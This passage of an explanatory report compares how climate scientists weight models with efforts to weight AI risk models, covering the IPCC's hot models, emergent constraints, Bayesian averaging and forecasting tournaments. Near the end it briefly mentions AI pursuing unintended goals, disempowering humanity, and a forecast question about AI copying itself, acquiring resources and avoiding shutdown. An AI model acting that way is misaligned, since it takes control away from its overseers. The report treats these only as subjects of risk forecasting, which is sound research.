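They then ran a harder test, treating each of 27 CMIP5 models in turn as the truth and using the CMIP6 models to predict it. They left out the CMIP6 models directly related to the one being predicted. Weighting improved the median score by 12% to 22%, depending on the scenario and period, but made the prediction worse in about 15% of cases, by up to about 25%. The worst case was the Japanese model MIROC-ESM. Its simulated past led the weights to favour models with less warming, but it then warmed more than the unweighted average.

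The largest improvements often came from models far from the ensemble's average, where there was most to correct. Brunner and colleagues expect the real climate to be closer to the average than those models are, partly because modellers tune their models to real observations. Weighting may therefore help less for the real Earth than the best test results suggest.

With weights from real observations, the projections shifted towards less warming:

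| Quantity | Unweighted mean | Weighted mean and likely (66%) range | Change in width of likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming by 2081–2100, high emissions | 4.1 °C | 3.7 °C (3.1 to 4.6) | 13% narrower |
| Warming by 2081–2100, low emissions | 1.1 °C | 1.0 °C (0.7 to 1.4) | 24% narrower |
| Transient climate response | 2.0 °C | 1.9 °C (1.6 to 2.2) | 38% narrower |

Warming in the first two rows is relative to 1995–2014. The *transient climate response* is the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after a gradual rise, before the oceans have finished warming. Its likely range without weights was 1.6 to 2.5 °C, so the weighting lowered the top of the range and left the bottom unchanged. The top fell because several of the models that warm fastest matched the past poorly. CanESM5, the Canadian model with a climate sensitivity of 5.64 °C, got less than a twentieth of an equal share, while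 the best model got about four times an equal share.

Different diagnostics can move the range the other way. Palmer, McSweeney and colleagues (2023) screened CMIP6 models on how well they represent the physical processes that matter for Europe's climate. The screening removed more of the models with less global warming, which raised the lower part of the projected range. They point out that weighting by global temperature trends has the opposite effect. A model can warm at a realistic rate and still simulate Europe badly, and the formula can't determine which kind of error matters more for a given projection.

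### Emergent constraints

For some diagnostics, models with a larger present-day value consistently project a larger future change. Climate scientists call this relationship an *emergent constraint* and can use the real observed value to narrow the projection.

The simplest way to do this is to fit a line through the models. Suppose four models have past warming trends of 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 °C per decade, and project 3.0, 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5 °C of future warming. These invented figures lie exactly on the line

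future warming = 1.5 + 10 × past trend

If the observed trend is 0.18 °C per decade, the line gives 3.3 °C, compared with a plain average of 3.75 °C. If the trend is 0.12 °C per decade, the line gives 2.7 °C, which is lower than any of the models. A weighted average can't fall outside the range of the models, so a line is more useful when the whole ensemble is biased, provided the relationship still holds beyond that range. Weighting has the advantage of keeping each simulation intact, so its temperature, rainfall and ice remain consistent with one another, which matters to anyone feeding the projections into a model of crops or floods.

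The two methods can also work together. *Climate Model Projections of 21st Century Global Warming* reports that the warming trend from 1970 to 2014 correlates well with future warming across CMIP6, and uses the trend to calculate weights. Brunner and colleagues report that two other studies used past warming to constrain the transient climate response and got likely ranges of 1.3 to 2.1 °C and 1.2 to 2.0 °C. Both ranges are somewhat lower than the one from five diagnostics, but they overlap with most of it.

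An emergent constraint can be a coincidence, because a climate model produces thousands of observable quantities and an ensemble has only a few dozen members, so some quantities will correlate with future warming by chance. If someone tested 100 unrelated quantities and accepted any correlation that had less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, about five would pass. Knutti and colleagues warn that constraints can look stronger than they are when the ensemble is small or the models share structural problems. A coincidence is less likely if the relationship has a physical explanation, such as the ice feedback in the Arctic, or if it also appears in a new generation of models. Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues write in *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) that scientists still debate whether many constraints hold across generations.

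### Bayesian model averaging

Statisticians have a more formal way to derive weights from data. In *Bayesian model averaging*, a model's weight is the probability that it is the true model, given the observations. The combined forecast is

p(outcome | data) = Σ p(outcome | model k) × p(model k | data)

where the sum runs over all the models. By Bayes' theorem, p(model k | data) is proportional to the model's probability before anyone saw the data, multiplied by how probable the model made the data. If two models start out equally plausible and one makes the observations three times as probable as the other, their weights are 75% and 25%.

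Sanderson and colleagues note that the formula with σ can also be read this way, with exp(−D²/σ²) as the probability of the observations under a model. In Bayesian model averaging, the assumed errors and the amount of data determine the strength of the weighting, whereas climate scientists tune σ until simulated futures fall inside the predicted range often enough.

Jiang, Shi and Raftery (2026), in *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models*, applied the statisticians' method to 37 CMIP6 models. For each model they fitted a line relating its simulated temperature to the total carbon dioxide emitted, and then measured how well that line matched the observed temperatures of 2016 to 2024. With s² as the average squared error after allowing for the way one year's error carries over into the next, the weight is proportional to

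(s²)^(−n/2)

where n is the number of years, here 9. Doubling a model's squared error divides its weight by 2^4.5, or about 23. With 35 years of data and the same doubling, the formula would divide the weight by about 185,000. As data accumulate, nearly all the weight goes to the best-fitting model in the set. That is right if one of the models is true, as the method assumes, but it is dangerous if all of them are approximations.

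No single model dominated in this case. The highest weight was 11%, about four times an equal share, and seven models had weights close to zero. Jiang and colleagues estimate 0.58 °C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide (90% range 0.37 to 0.79), compared with the IPCC's estimate of 0.45 °C (range 0.27 to 0.63). If emissions follow current trends, their median projection for 2100 is 2.67 °C, compared with 2.39 °C using the IPCC's figure. They report warmer projections than the unweighted ensemble's, whereas Brunner and colleagues' weights made the projections cooler.

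The studies weight many of the same models, but Jiang and colleagues used nine years of global temperature, while Brunner and colleagues used 35 years of temperature and pressure maps. The quantities also differ, because Jiang and colleagues fit a line in which carbon dioxide is the only cause of warming. Its slope may therefore include some of the warming from other gases, which the IPCC's figure leaves out. In Jiang and colleagues' own tests, their method used data from 2016 to 2024 to reconstruct the warming from 1961 to 2014, and the observations stayed largely within its ranges. But good performance on past temperatures doesn't settle even whether weighting should raise or lower the projection.

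### Errors that all the models share

A perfect-model test compares models only with one another, so it can't detect an error that all of them make. Suppose every model omits a process that will add 1 °C of warming by 2100. Whichever model is treated as the truth omits it too, so the others can predict its future well and the test gives a good result. But the process does operate on the real Earth, which ends up a degree warmer than the weighted models project. Changing σ would not fix this, because no model in the ensemble includes the process.

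Knutti and colleagues accept this limit. They call the test necessary and say that a method deserves more confidence if it passes, but that the results mean less when models share biases or when the ensemble contains many copies or too few members. AI risk models as they stand could not take even this limited test, because each model must simulate a past and a future in comparable terms. An argument like Carlsmith's gives a single probability and has no simulated past from which to measure a distance.

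A much stronger test would weight the models on real data up to some date, then check the projection against what happened next. In 2017 Knutti and colleagues thought this was rarely possible. Early records were short and poor, natural variability hid the signal over short periods, and modellers had already used the later data to develop their models. Because there is only one Earth, a good or bad result could also be luck.

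The prospects have since improved. The standard historical runs of CMIP6 end in 2014, which leaves about a decade of observations that modellers could not have used to build those models. Watson-Parris and colleagues reserve that decade for testing in a public benchmark. To estimate how much it could narrow predictions, they treated one model's simulated temperatures as the real record and tried to predict that model's warming by 2050. With data up to 2014, the prediction still spanned almost 1 °C. High climate sensitivity with strong cooling from aerosols (fine particles that mostly reflect sunlight) fitted the record about as well as low sensitivity with weak cooling. Adding data from 2015 to 2025 largely distinguished between these explanations and roughly halved the prediction's variance.

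This exercise again used a model as the truth. Nearly all the information came from one number, the amount of warming since 2014, which isn't enough to rank dozens of models reliably. Watson-Parris and colleagues therefore use it to identify models that are inconsistent with the observed warming. They treat the idea that a good score on the reserved decade means a good projection for 2050 as a hypothesis to test as more years of data arrive. They also report that there is still no consensus on how present-day observations should constrain projections.

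Since no single test can validate a set of weights, Knutti and colleagues argue that anyone who weights models must:

- show the unweighted results beside the weighted ones
- test whether the result holds with other diagnostics and other measures of distance
- explain the choice of diagnostics, including the physical reasons why they matter
- assess the uncertainty in the observations
- try different datasets, periods, seasons and levels of spatial averaging
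- check whether the weights make the result overconfident, for example with a perfect-model test

If the result changes much under any of these checks, σ is probably too small. Knutti and colleagues think the best value often lies between aggressive weighting and equal weights. For many projections, though, scientists don't know which diagnostics matter, and Knutti and colleagues suggest that equal weights may be the safest option in those cases.

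## How the IPCC handled models that warm too fast

When the IPCC assessed future warming in 2021, it had good reason to distrust its ensemble of models, CMIP6. About 18% of the models had a climate sensitivity above 5 °C, and 27% were more sensitive than any model of the previous generation, according to *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022), a Carbon Brief guest article by the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather and colleagues. A large 2020 review by Sherwood and colleagues had concluded that the true climate sensitivity was very likely between 2.2 and 4.9 °C. Climate scientists use the term *hot models* for models that are much more sensitive than the evidence supports, such as CanESM5, at 5.64 °C.

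The hot models were at least as sophisticated as the rest. *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report (2021), traces some of their high warming to better simulation of clouds. Many older models had too much ice in clouds that mix ice with liquid water. As the air warmed, the ice turned into droplets, which reflect more sunlight, and this slowed the simulated warming. When modellers corrected the clouds using laboratory, field and satellite measurements, this effect weakened and some models warmed more. Improving one part of a model can make its overall result worse if the old error had been cancelling another one.

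### Four lines of evidence for climate sensitivity

Up to its third report, in 2001, the IPCC took its range for climate sensitivity mainly from the models. In 2021 it left the models' sensitivities out of the calculation. Scientists had already used the models to interpret other evidence, for example to convert local temperatures in the distant past into a global average, so adding the models as a separate line of evidence would have counted some information twice. The models also share code, and modelling groups sometimes retune or drop a model that behaves oddly before they publish it, which can change the range of published sensitivities, intentionally or not.

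The IPCC combined four other lines of evidence. It uses *likely* to mean a probability of at least 66%, and *very likely* to mean at least 90%.

| Evidence | Central estimate | Likely | Very likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process understanding | 3.4 °C | 2.5 to 5.1 °C | 2.1 to 7.7 °C |
| Historical warming | 2.5 to 3.5 °C | above 2.2 °C | above 1.8 °C |
| Past climates | 3.3 to 3.4 °C | below 4.5 °C | above 1.5 °C |
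| Emergent constraints | 2.4 to 3.3 °C | – | 1.5 to 5.0 °C |
| Combined | 3 °C | 2.5 to 4.0 °C | 2.0 to 5.0 °C |

*Process understanding* starts from an equation for climate sensitivity, S:

S = F / λ

Here F is the extra energy that doubled carbon dioxide traps, about 3.93 watts per square metre, and λ is the extra energy the planet loses to space for each degree of warming. Scientists estimate λ by adding up the effects of water vapour, clouds, snow, ice and other factors. The IPCC's best estimate of 3 °C corresponds to a λ of 1.3. Because sensitivity is F divided by λ, lowering λ changes the result more than raising it by the same amount. Raising λ by 0.5 gives 2.2 °C, 0.8 °C below the best estimate, while lowering it by 0.5 gives 4.9 °C, 1.9 °C above. This makes a high sensitivity harder to rule out than a low one.

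Historical warming allows a more direct estimate of λ. Between the late nineteenth century and 2006–2019, the planet warmed by 1.03 °C. Human and natural influences added 2.20 watts per square metre, of which 0.59 was still accumulating, mostly in the oceans. The warming had therefore increased the loss to space by 1.61 watts. Dividing by 1.03 gives a λ of 1.56, which implies a sensitivity of 2.5 °C.

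But λ depends on where the warming happens, which climate scientists call the *pattern effect*. So far the sea has warmed relatively strongly in the western tropical Pacific, where warming readily increases heat loss to space, and relatively weakly in the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean, where it does not. Scientists expect λ to fall as the slower regions catch up. If λ falls by 0.1, the sensitivity is 2.7 °C. If it falls by around 0.5, the IPCC's median is 3.5 °C, with a 5–95% range of 1.7 to 13.8 °C. The effect is very large in the American model GFDL-CM4, which has a sensitivity of 5.0 °C, although the same calculation applied to its simulated history gives 1.8 °C. Historical warming therefore limits how low the sensitivity can be but barely limits how high.

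Past climates provide more information about the upper end. The last ice age was much colder than today and the Pliocene, about three million years ago, was warmer, and in both cases the temperature had time to settle. Scientists reconstruct those temperatures from indirect traces, so the estimates are also uncertain. The IPCC used only emergent constraints based on global temperature or the global energy balance. It set aside those based on details such as tropical clouds, because they are valid only if the models get every other process right.

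Several weak pieces of evidence can support a fairly strong conclusion if they are independent. As an invented example, suppose there is initially a 20% chance that climate sensitivity is above 5 °C, and two observations are each three times as likely if it is lower. The odds fall from 1:4 to 1:12 and then to 1:36, so the chance falls to 7.7% and then to 2.7%. If the second observation only repeats the first, the chance should stay at 7.7%.

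The IPCC's lines of evidence overlap, since some emergent constraints use the same temperature record as the historical estimate. The IPCC therefore combined them by judgement, rounding to the nearest half degree, instead of multiplying probabilities. It set the very likely range at 2 °C to 5 °C. The lower bound had broad support. Only the emergent constraints gave the upper bound directly, but Sherwood and colleagues had reached nearly the same figure by combining the other three lines statistically. The IPCC then placed each end of the likely range about halfway between the best estimate and the corresponding very likely bound.

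Jiang and colleagues object that the IPCC's reliance on expert judgement makes its estimates hard to validate and the sources of uncertainty hard to separate. A formal calculation would be easier to check, but people would still have to judge what prior probabilities to use and how far the lines of evidence overlap.

### From sensitivity to projected warming

Climate sensitivity describes where the temperature eventually settles, so the IPCC still needed projections for this century. The *AR6 WGI Report* (2021), the physical science volume of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment, produced them in two ways and averaged the results.

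It began with three published studies that had each used observed warming to constrain the CMIP6 projections, and averaged their ranges. It also ran an *emulator*, a model so simple that it can take any chosen sensitivity. Two numbers determine how this emulator responds: λ, and a number κ for how readily the ocean takes up heat. If T is the transient climate response (the warming at the moment of doubling), then

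κ = F/T − F/S

With F rounded to 4.0 and the IPCC's best estimates of 3 °C for S and 1.8 °C for T, λ is 1.33 and κ is 0.89. Running the emulator with the ends of the assessed ranges instead gives a range of warming.

The table compares the unweighted CMIP6 ensemble with the IPCC's assessed warming for 2081–2100, relative to 1850–1900.

| Emissions | CMIP6 mean and 5–95% range | Assessed central estimate and very likely range |
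|---|---|---|
| Very low | 1.5 °C (1.0 to 2.2) | 1.4 °C (1.0 to 1.8) |
| Low | 2.0 °C (1.3 to 2.8) | 1.8 °C (1.3 to 2.4) |
| Intermediate | 2.9 °C (2.1 to 4.0) | 2.7 °C (2.1 to 3.5) |
| High | 3.9 °C (2.8 to 5.5) | 3.6 °C (2.8 to 4.6) |
| Very high | 4.8 °C (3.6 to 6.5) | 4.4 °C (3.3 to 5.7) |

The assessment mostly lowered the top of the range of projected warming. Under high emissions, the upper end fell by 0.9 °C and the lower end did not change. Brunner and colleagues' performance weights had also lowered the projections, mainly by reducing the influence of hot models.

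It will take decades to find out which column is more accurate, because the two sets of central estimates differ by no more than 0.1 °C for 2021–2040. The planet is now warming by 0.27 °C per decade, according to Carbon Brief's *How a record-high 'energy imbalance' is driving global warming*. That is within the range of the IPCC's central estimates for 2010 to 2035, which run from 0.21 to 0.30 °C per decade depending on emissions, but the unweighted models would have done about as well over so short a time.

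The IPCC still used equal weighting, but applied it to methods instead of individual models. It averaged the ranges from the three studies, then averaged the result with the emulator's range. These methods aren't independent either, because the three studies and the IPCC's range for the transient climate response all draw on the warming of recent decades.

BloombergQuint's *Why Are Some Climate Models Running Red Hot?* reports that the IPCC had "ended" model democracy. The IPCC did so for global temperature and some quantities that rise and fall with it. For others, such as rainfall over land and atmospheric circulation, it found no robust evidence with which to constrain the models. It kept the unweighted ensemble range for these, treated it as only a likely range, and stated that there was no universal, robust weighting method. In its 2013 report, the IPCC had selected models for projecting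 Arctic sea ice by how well they matched observations, but a later study found that natural variability had contaminated the selection.

### Studies that kept averaging every model

The IPCC gave its assessed warming as a yearly global average, which was of limited use to people who study the effects of climate change. A study of harvests or floods needs daily temperature and rainfall for a particular region. Only the full models supply those data, and many researchers kept averaging all the models. In *Climate simulations* (2022), a comment in the journal *Nature*, Hausfather and colleagues warned against this and urged researchers to follow the IPCC and consider how well models agree with other evidence.

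In their Carbon Brief article, Hausfather and colleagues calculate that assessed warming in 2100 is 0.2 to 0.7 °C lower than the CMIP6 average, depending on emissions. Relative to 2015–2020, that is 15% to 29% less warming. Studies that use the plain average will therefore tend to exaggerate heatwaves, sea ice loss and crop damage. Climate Foresight's *The "hot model" problem* gives the example of a study that projected a mass extinction of ocean species in a scenario with about 18 °C of warming by 2300.

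Comparisons between generations of models can also mislead. Lange (2022) points out in *Too Hot To Be True* that the effects of climate change appear earlier and are larger by 2100 in simulations based on CMIP6 than in those based on CMIP5. A reader could take this as new knowledge about crops or rivers, when part of the difference comes from the CMIP6 models' higher sensitivity.

Hausfather and colleagues recommend two remedies. One is to keep only models whose transient climate response falls within the IPCC's likely range of 1.4 to 2.2 °C. The average of the remaining models closely matches the assessed global warming, but this screen discards 40% of the ensemble. Screening on climate sensitivity instead would discard 60%.

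The other remedy is to organise results by *global warming level* instead of by date. Suppose a hot model reaches 2 °C of warming in 2040 and a cooler one reaches it in 2060. A researcher can combine the hot model's rainfall from around 2040 with the cooler model's from around 2060 to estimate rainfall in a world at 2 °C. This way, researchers can use even the hot models. The method doesn't show when the world will reach 2 °C, which requires a separate estimate of global temperature. It also works less well where the speed of warming or the location of air pollution affects the result.

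Screening can exclude high climate sensitivities that are unlikely but possible. The IPCC's assessment leaves roughly a 5% chance that climate sensitivity is above 5 °C. The full ensemble overstates this chance, with 18% of its models above that value, but an ensemble screened on climate sensitivity has none. The hot models' combined weight would fall to 5% if each had about a quarter of the weight of any other model. Hausfather and colleagues suggest using the hot models separately to study unlikely but severe outcomes. The IPCC considers it problematic to weight or exclude a model solely because of its sensitivity, and wants modellers to compare the model's simulations with observations instead.

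Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022) replied in *Nature* with a letter titled *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models*. They have a good case, because a model can be too sensitive and still correctly simulate how a given amount of warming changes a region's rainfall. Hausfather and colleagues accept that screening loses such information. Future drought risk in southwestern North America, for example, is very uncertain but largely unrelated to the models' sensitivity.

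Hulme's *Climate alone won't define future worlds* objects to a different claim in the *Nature* comment, that the world largely looks the same at 2 °C however it gets there. Hulme argues that worlds with the same warming could differ radically in their economies, politics and technology. This limits how much we can infer from a warming level about the harm people will suffer, but it is not an argument for or against hot models.

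A gentler alternative to screening is to choose weights that bring the ensemble as a whole into line with outside evidence. Grusdt and colleagues tried this with 38 CMIP6 models, using the probabilities for climate sensitivity from Sherwood and colleagues. They had to say in advance how probable each set of weights was. Treating every set as equally probable looks neutral, but it kept the result close to the plain average. If the models' sensitivities have a standard deviation of s, the weighted averages then have a standard deviation of only

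s / √(N + 1)

where N is the number of models. For 38 models this is 0.16 s, so hardly any set of weights produces an average far from the middle. When Grusdt and colleagues started from a distribution that favours uneven weights, the standard deviation rose to 0.71 s and the evidence could move the average towards 3 °C.

### Different observations, different rankings

The case against the hot models depends heavily on warming since the 1970s. The longer record since 1850 hardly distinguishes between models, because strong aerosol cooling can mask a high climate sensitivity. Total aerosol cooling changed less after the 1970s, when the hot models generally warmed more than the planet did. Two studies of this period gave best estimates of 2.8 and 2.6 °C for climate sensitivity. But in 2021, the IPCC thought it more likely than not that natural variability had made such estimates too low.

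Armour, Proistosescu and colleagues (2024), in *Sea-surface temperature pattern effects have slowed global warming*, found a deeper problem with using recent warming to constrain projections. In CMIP5 and CMIP6 models, recent and long-term warming have similar geographical patterns, so a model that has warmed a lot recently will usually warm a lot in the long term. This relationship produces the emergent constraint. But the real ocean has warmed in a pattern that the models fail to reproduce, and this pattern has slowed global warming. They conclude that constraints based on recent warming underestimate both climate sensitivity and future temperatures.

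Suppose that sensitivity is proportional to recent warming across the models, and that the observed warming corresponds to a sensitivity of 2.6 °C. If the unusual pattern had reduced the real warming by 20% (an invented figure), the corrected estimate would be 2.6 / 0.8, or 3.25 °C. A perfect-model test would not reveal the error, because the models share it. A hot model might also fail to match recent warming because its ocean warmed in the wrong places, even if its sensitivity were right.

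Models can also be tested against satellite measurements of the sunlight the Earth absorbs and the heat it sends back to space. The gap between the two, the *energy imbalance*, grew between 2001 and 2023. Myhre, Hodnebrog and Loeb (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, report that models with low climate sensitivity, at the opposite end of the range from the hot ones, fail to reproduce this trend. The mismatch is clearest when absorbed sunlight and outgoing heat are considered separately.

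The satellite evidence is not conclusive, because 23 years is a short record and climate models in general underestimate the growth of the imbalance. Live Science's *Earth's energy imbalance is much more extreme than climate models show* quotes climate scientist Seiji Yukimoto, who suspects that the models misrepresent how clouds respond to changes in aerosols. If that is the main cause of the underestimate, a highly sensitive model could come closest to the satellite data for the wrong reason.

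The choice of observation already affects practical projections. *Constraints on climate change stabilization based on observations of Earth's energy imbalance* uses the satellite record to project how long the planet will keep gaining heat. It finds that a reversal before the early 2040s is very unlikely, even with low emissions. That date is more than ten years later than earlier estimates suggested.

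Other observations add to the disagreement:

| Observation | What it implies about climate sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Warming since 1850 | Hardly separates high from low |
| Warming since the 1970s | Counts against high values; best estimates of 2.6 and 2.8 °C |
| Past cold and warm periods | Count against both extremes, though few extreme models have simulated them |
| Low clouds in the tropics | Typically 3.5 to 4 °C, with values below 3 °C often improbable |
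| Short-term swings in global temperature | 2.8 °C using CMIP5 models, 3.7 °C using CMIP6 models |
| Energy imbalance, 2001–2023 | Counts against low values |

Weighting the ensemble by warming since the 1970s would put many of the less sensitive models near the top, but weighting it by the energy imbalance would move them towards the bottom. Both observations have a plausible physical connection to future warming, and choosing σ in the weighting formula doesn't determine which should count for more. For short-term temperature swings, changing the ensemble alone moved the estimate by almost a degree.

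The IPCC's range for climate sensitivity is fairly well protected against this problem because it rests on several lines of evidence, and the IPCC judged it improbable that all of them were biased in the same direction. Its projections for this century are more vulnerable. They depend on the transient climate response, and in estimating that, the IPCC gave slightly more weight to historical warming and emergent constraints. Half of the final average for the projections also came from studies that constrained the models with observed warming. If Armour and colleagues are right, the assessed warming may be somewhat too low. Assessors will face the same choice of evidence when they use the CMIP7 models, whatever those models' sensitivities.

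The IPCC could overrule its ensemble because it had evidence about climate sensitivity that did not come from counting models. For AI risk, the nearest equivalent of process understanding would be experiments on how often, and under what conditions, trained AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. Records of incidents and near misses could serve as the historical record, and earlier dangerous technologies as a rough substitute for past climates. But each kind of evidence would bear on only some steps of a risk model. Experiments on current systems could help someone revise Carlsmith's 40% probability that safe systems are much harder to build, but would be much less useful for revising his 40% probability that a trillion-dollar disaster grows into the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Well-tested physics connects all four of the IPCC's lines of evidence to the same quantity.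 Nobody has a comparable way to convert a count of AI incidents into a probability of catastrophe, so two people could agree on all the outside evidence and still disagree about which risk models it supports.

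## Whether AI risk models can be scored on their track record

Some AI risk modellers want to use the climate method directly. Jackson and colleagues report that their workshop moved towards agreement on using several risk models instead of a single unified one. One reason is that a model showing clearly whether a risk has crossed a regulator's threshold may be a poor guide to which safeguard reduces it most. The other is uncertainty about how the models should be structured. They suggest that comparing and averaging models with different assumptions "may be the most principled and defensible path forward". They cite Bayesian model averaging as a precedent. It weights each model by its probability given the data. Their evidence that it works comes from weather forecasting, where it gave well-calibrated probabilities (events given a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time) and narrower ranges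 than the raw ensemble.

### Weights need outcomes

The same report explains why this is difficult for AI. Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but the AI catastrophes that people model have not happened, and near misses are poorly documented. Nobody can validate a risk model without outcomes, which the model is meant to help people prevent. The workshop did not resolve this problem. Without data, Bayesian model averaging returns the analyst's starting weights.

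Weather forecasters can easily score their models, because they can check a forecast of tomorrow's temperature the next day at every weather station. A hundred stations provide 3,000 comparisons in a month. The comparisons aren't fully independent, but there are enough to check whether the temperature falls inside the forecast's 90% range about 90% of the time, and to change the models' weights if it doesn't.

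Climate scientists can't yet observe the climate of 2100, but they have decades of measurements of the quantity they project, and the same physics governs past and future warming. Even so, the IPCC found no universal, robust method for weighting climate models. Most AI risk models predict a catastrophe that has never occurred, and they predict little else that anyone has measured.

Waiting for the outcome wouldn't help much either. Suppose that in mid-2023 somebody gave equal weight to two models, one with a 25% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and one with a 0.1% chance. If the first model's risk is spread evenly over the years, getting to the end of 2026 without a catastrophe would reduce its weight from 50% to 49.7%. Getting to 2100 without one would reduce it only to 43%, because that model also gave a safe outcome a 75% chance. A catastrophe would raise its weight to 99.6%, but there might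 be no survivors to use the result.

### Near-term accuracy

An obvious substitute is to score people on their predictions of near-term AI developments. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, and treats the results as a key input for weighting longer-range forecasts. An earlier tournament, which an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015, showed that some people and methods predict world events much better than others. People with an outstanding record on such questions are called *superforecasters*.

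The Forecasting Research Institute has run the most direct test of the idea. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts made predictions about threats to humanity, some for the next few years and some for 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

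| Measure of AI progress | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. An earlier contest, which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked from 2021 to 2023, had a similar result. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the best-calibrated forecasts came from Steinhardt himself and from the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Superforecasters on another platform were furthest off. Machine learning researchers improved by the second year, while the superforecasters kept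 predicting too little progress.

The weight the tournament's experts should get depends on how independent the four results are. If they were fully independent, Bayesian averaging would multiply the probabilities each group gave the results. The experts' product is about 65 times the superforecasters', which would give the experts 98.5% of the weight. But all four results largely reflect one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models. Counting that surprise once, using each group's average probability, gives the experts only 72%.

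The experts' advantage may reflect a tendency to expect fast progress in their own fields, rather than a better understanding of AI. That tendency would make experts look skilful in any field that happens to move quickly. On climate technology, where progress was slower than forecast, experts did worse than superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast had been $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts.

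Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, so pooling all the forecasts helped far more than knowing which group to trust would have.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Scoring AI risk models on their track record would have the same problem, because a rule that always predicts no catastrophe would have a perfect record until a catastrophe happened.

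The tournament's organisers had hoped to learn whether accurate forecasters expect more or less danger, but the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Weighting the participants by accuracy would therefore leave the pooled estimate of risk roughly unchanged. The organisers found nothing like the emergent constraint that links past and future warming in climate models.

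This doesn't rule out such a relationship. Most of the 38 questions were not about AI, so a link specific to AI forecasting could be hidden. On the four AI measures, the group that did better was also more worried about extinction from AI, but the two groups differ in many other ways, including how they were chosen.

### Questions that divide the two sides

Another approach is to look for events on which people with high and low risk estimates make different predictions. The Institute tried this in April and May 2023, in what it called an *adversarial collaboration*. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 11 sceptical and 11 concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, debating and forecasting. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and members of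 the effective altruism community.

At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.1% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the remaining gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Some of the movement had nothing to do with the debate, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said it was because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously.

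The participants proposed questions that would have an answer by 2030 and might change somebody's mind. For each one they estimated how likely the event was and what their risk estimate would be if it happened. From these figures Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how informative the question was. Let U be the catastrophe and C the event in question. The expected information is

P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

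where

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

measures how far a probability has moved from q to p. They then divided the result by the information a person would get from an oracle who knew whether the catastrophe would happen.

In one example, Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will show a particular dangerous behaviour by 2030. If it does, her estimate of catastrophe will rise to 28%, and if not, it will fall to 15.7%. With natural logarithms, the two values of D are 0.0184 and 0.0061, and the expected information is 0.0104, about 2% of the 0.500 the oracle would provide. That was typical of the better questions for the concerned group. Even when each person could choose the question most informative to them, the median was 5% of the oracle's value for the concerned group and 10% for the sceptics.

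The table gives each group's median answers for six of the questions. (Because every figure is a separate median, the rows don't obey the laws of probability exactly.)

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event: concerned / sceptical | Concerned group's risk estimate if it happens / if not | Sceptical group's risk estimate if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
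| Three of five named AI safety researchers say they have halved their own risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of a set of famous open mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
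| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% / 19% | 26% / 21% | 0.2% / 0.1% |

The most informative question for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The concerned group would learn most if the safety researchers changed their minds, and the sceptics if the superforecasters did. The sceptics' median estimate would not move if the safety researchers became less worried. Such questions are little use for scoring models, because they measure other people's opinions rather than what happens in the world.

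The question that would bring the two sides closest together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants, a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael. Blake put the risk at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If testers found these abilities, Blake's estimate would rise to 0.22% and Yael's to 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If they didn't, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4% and the gap would narrow to about 19 points.

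Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. With a compromise of about 22%, the expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or 21.6 points, about one point less than before. On the logarithmic scale that the study uses, the answer would close 5.35% of the gap.

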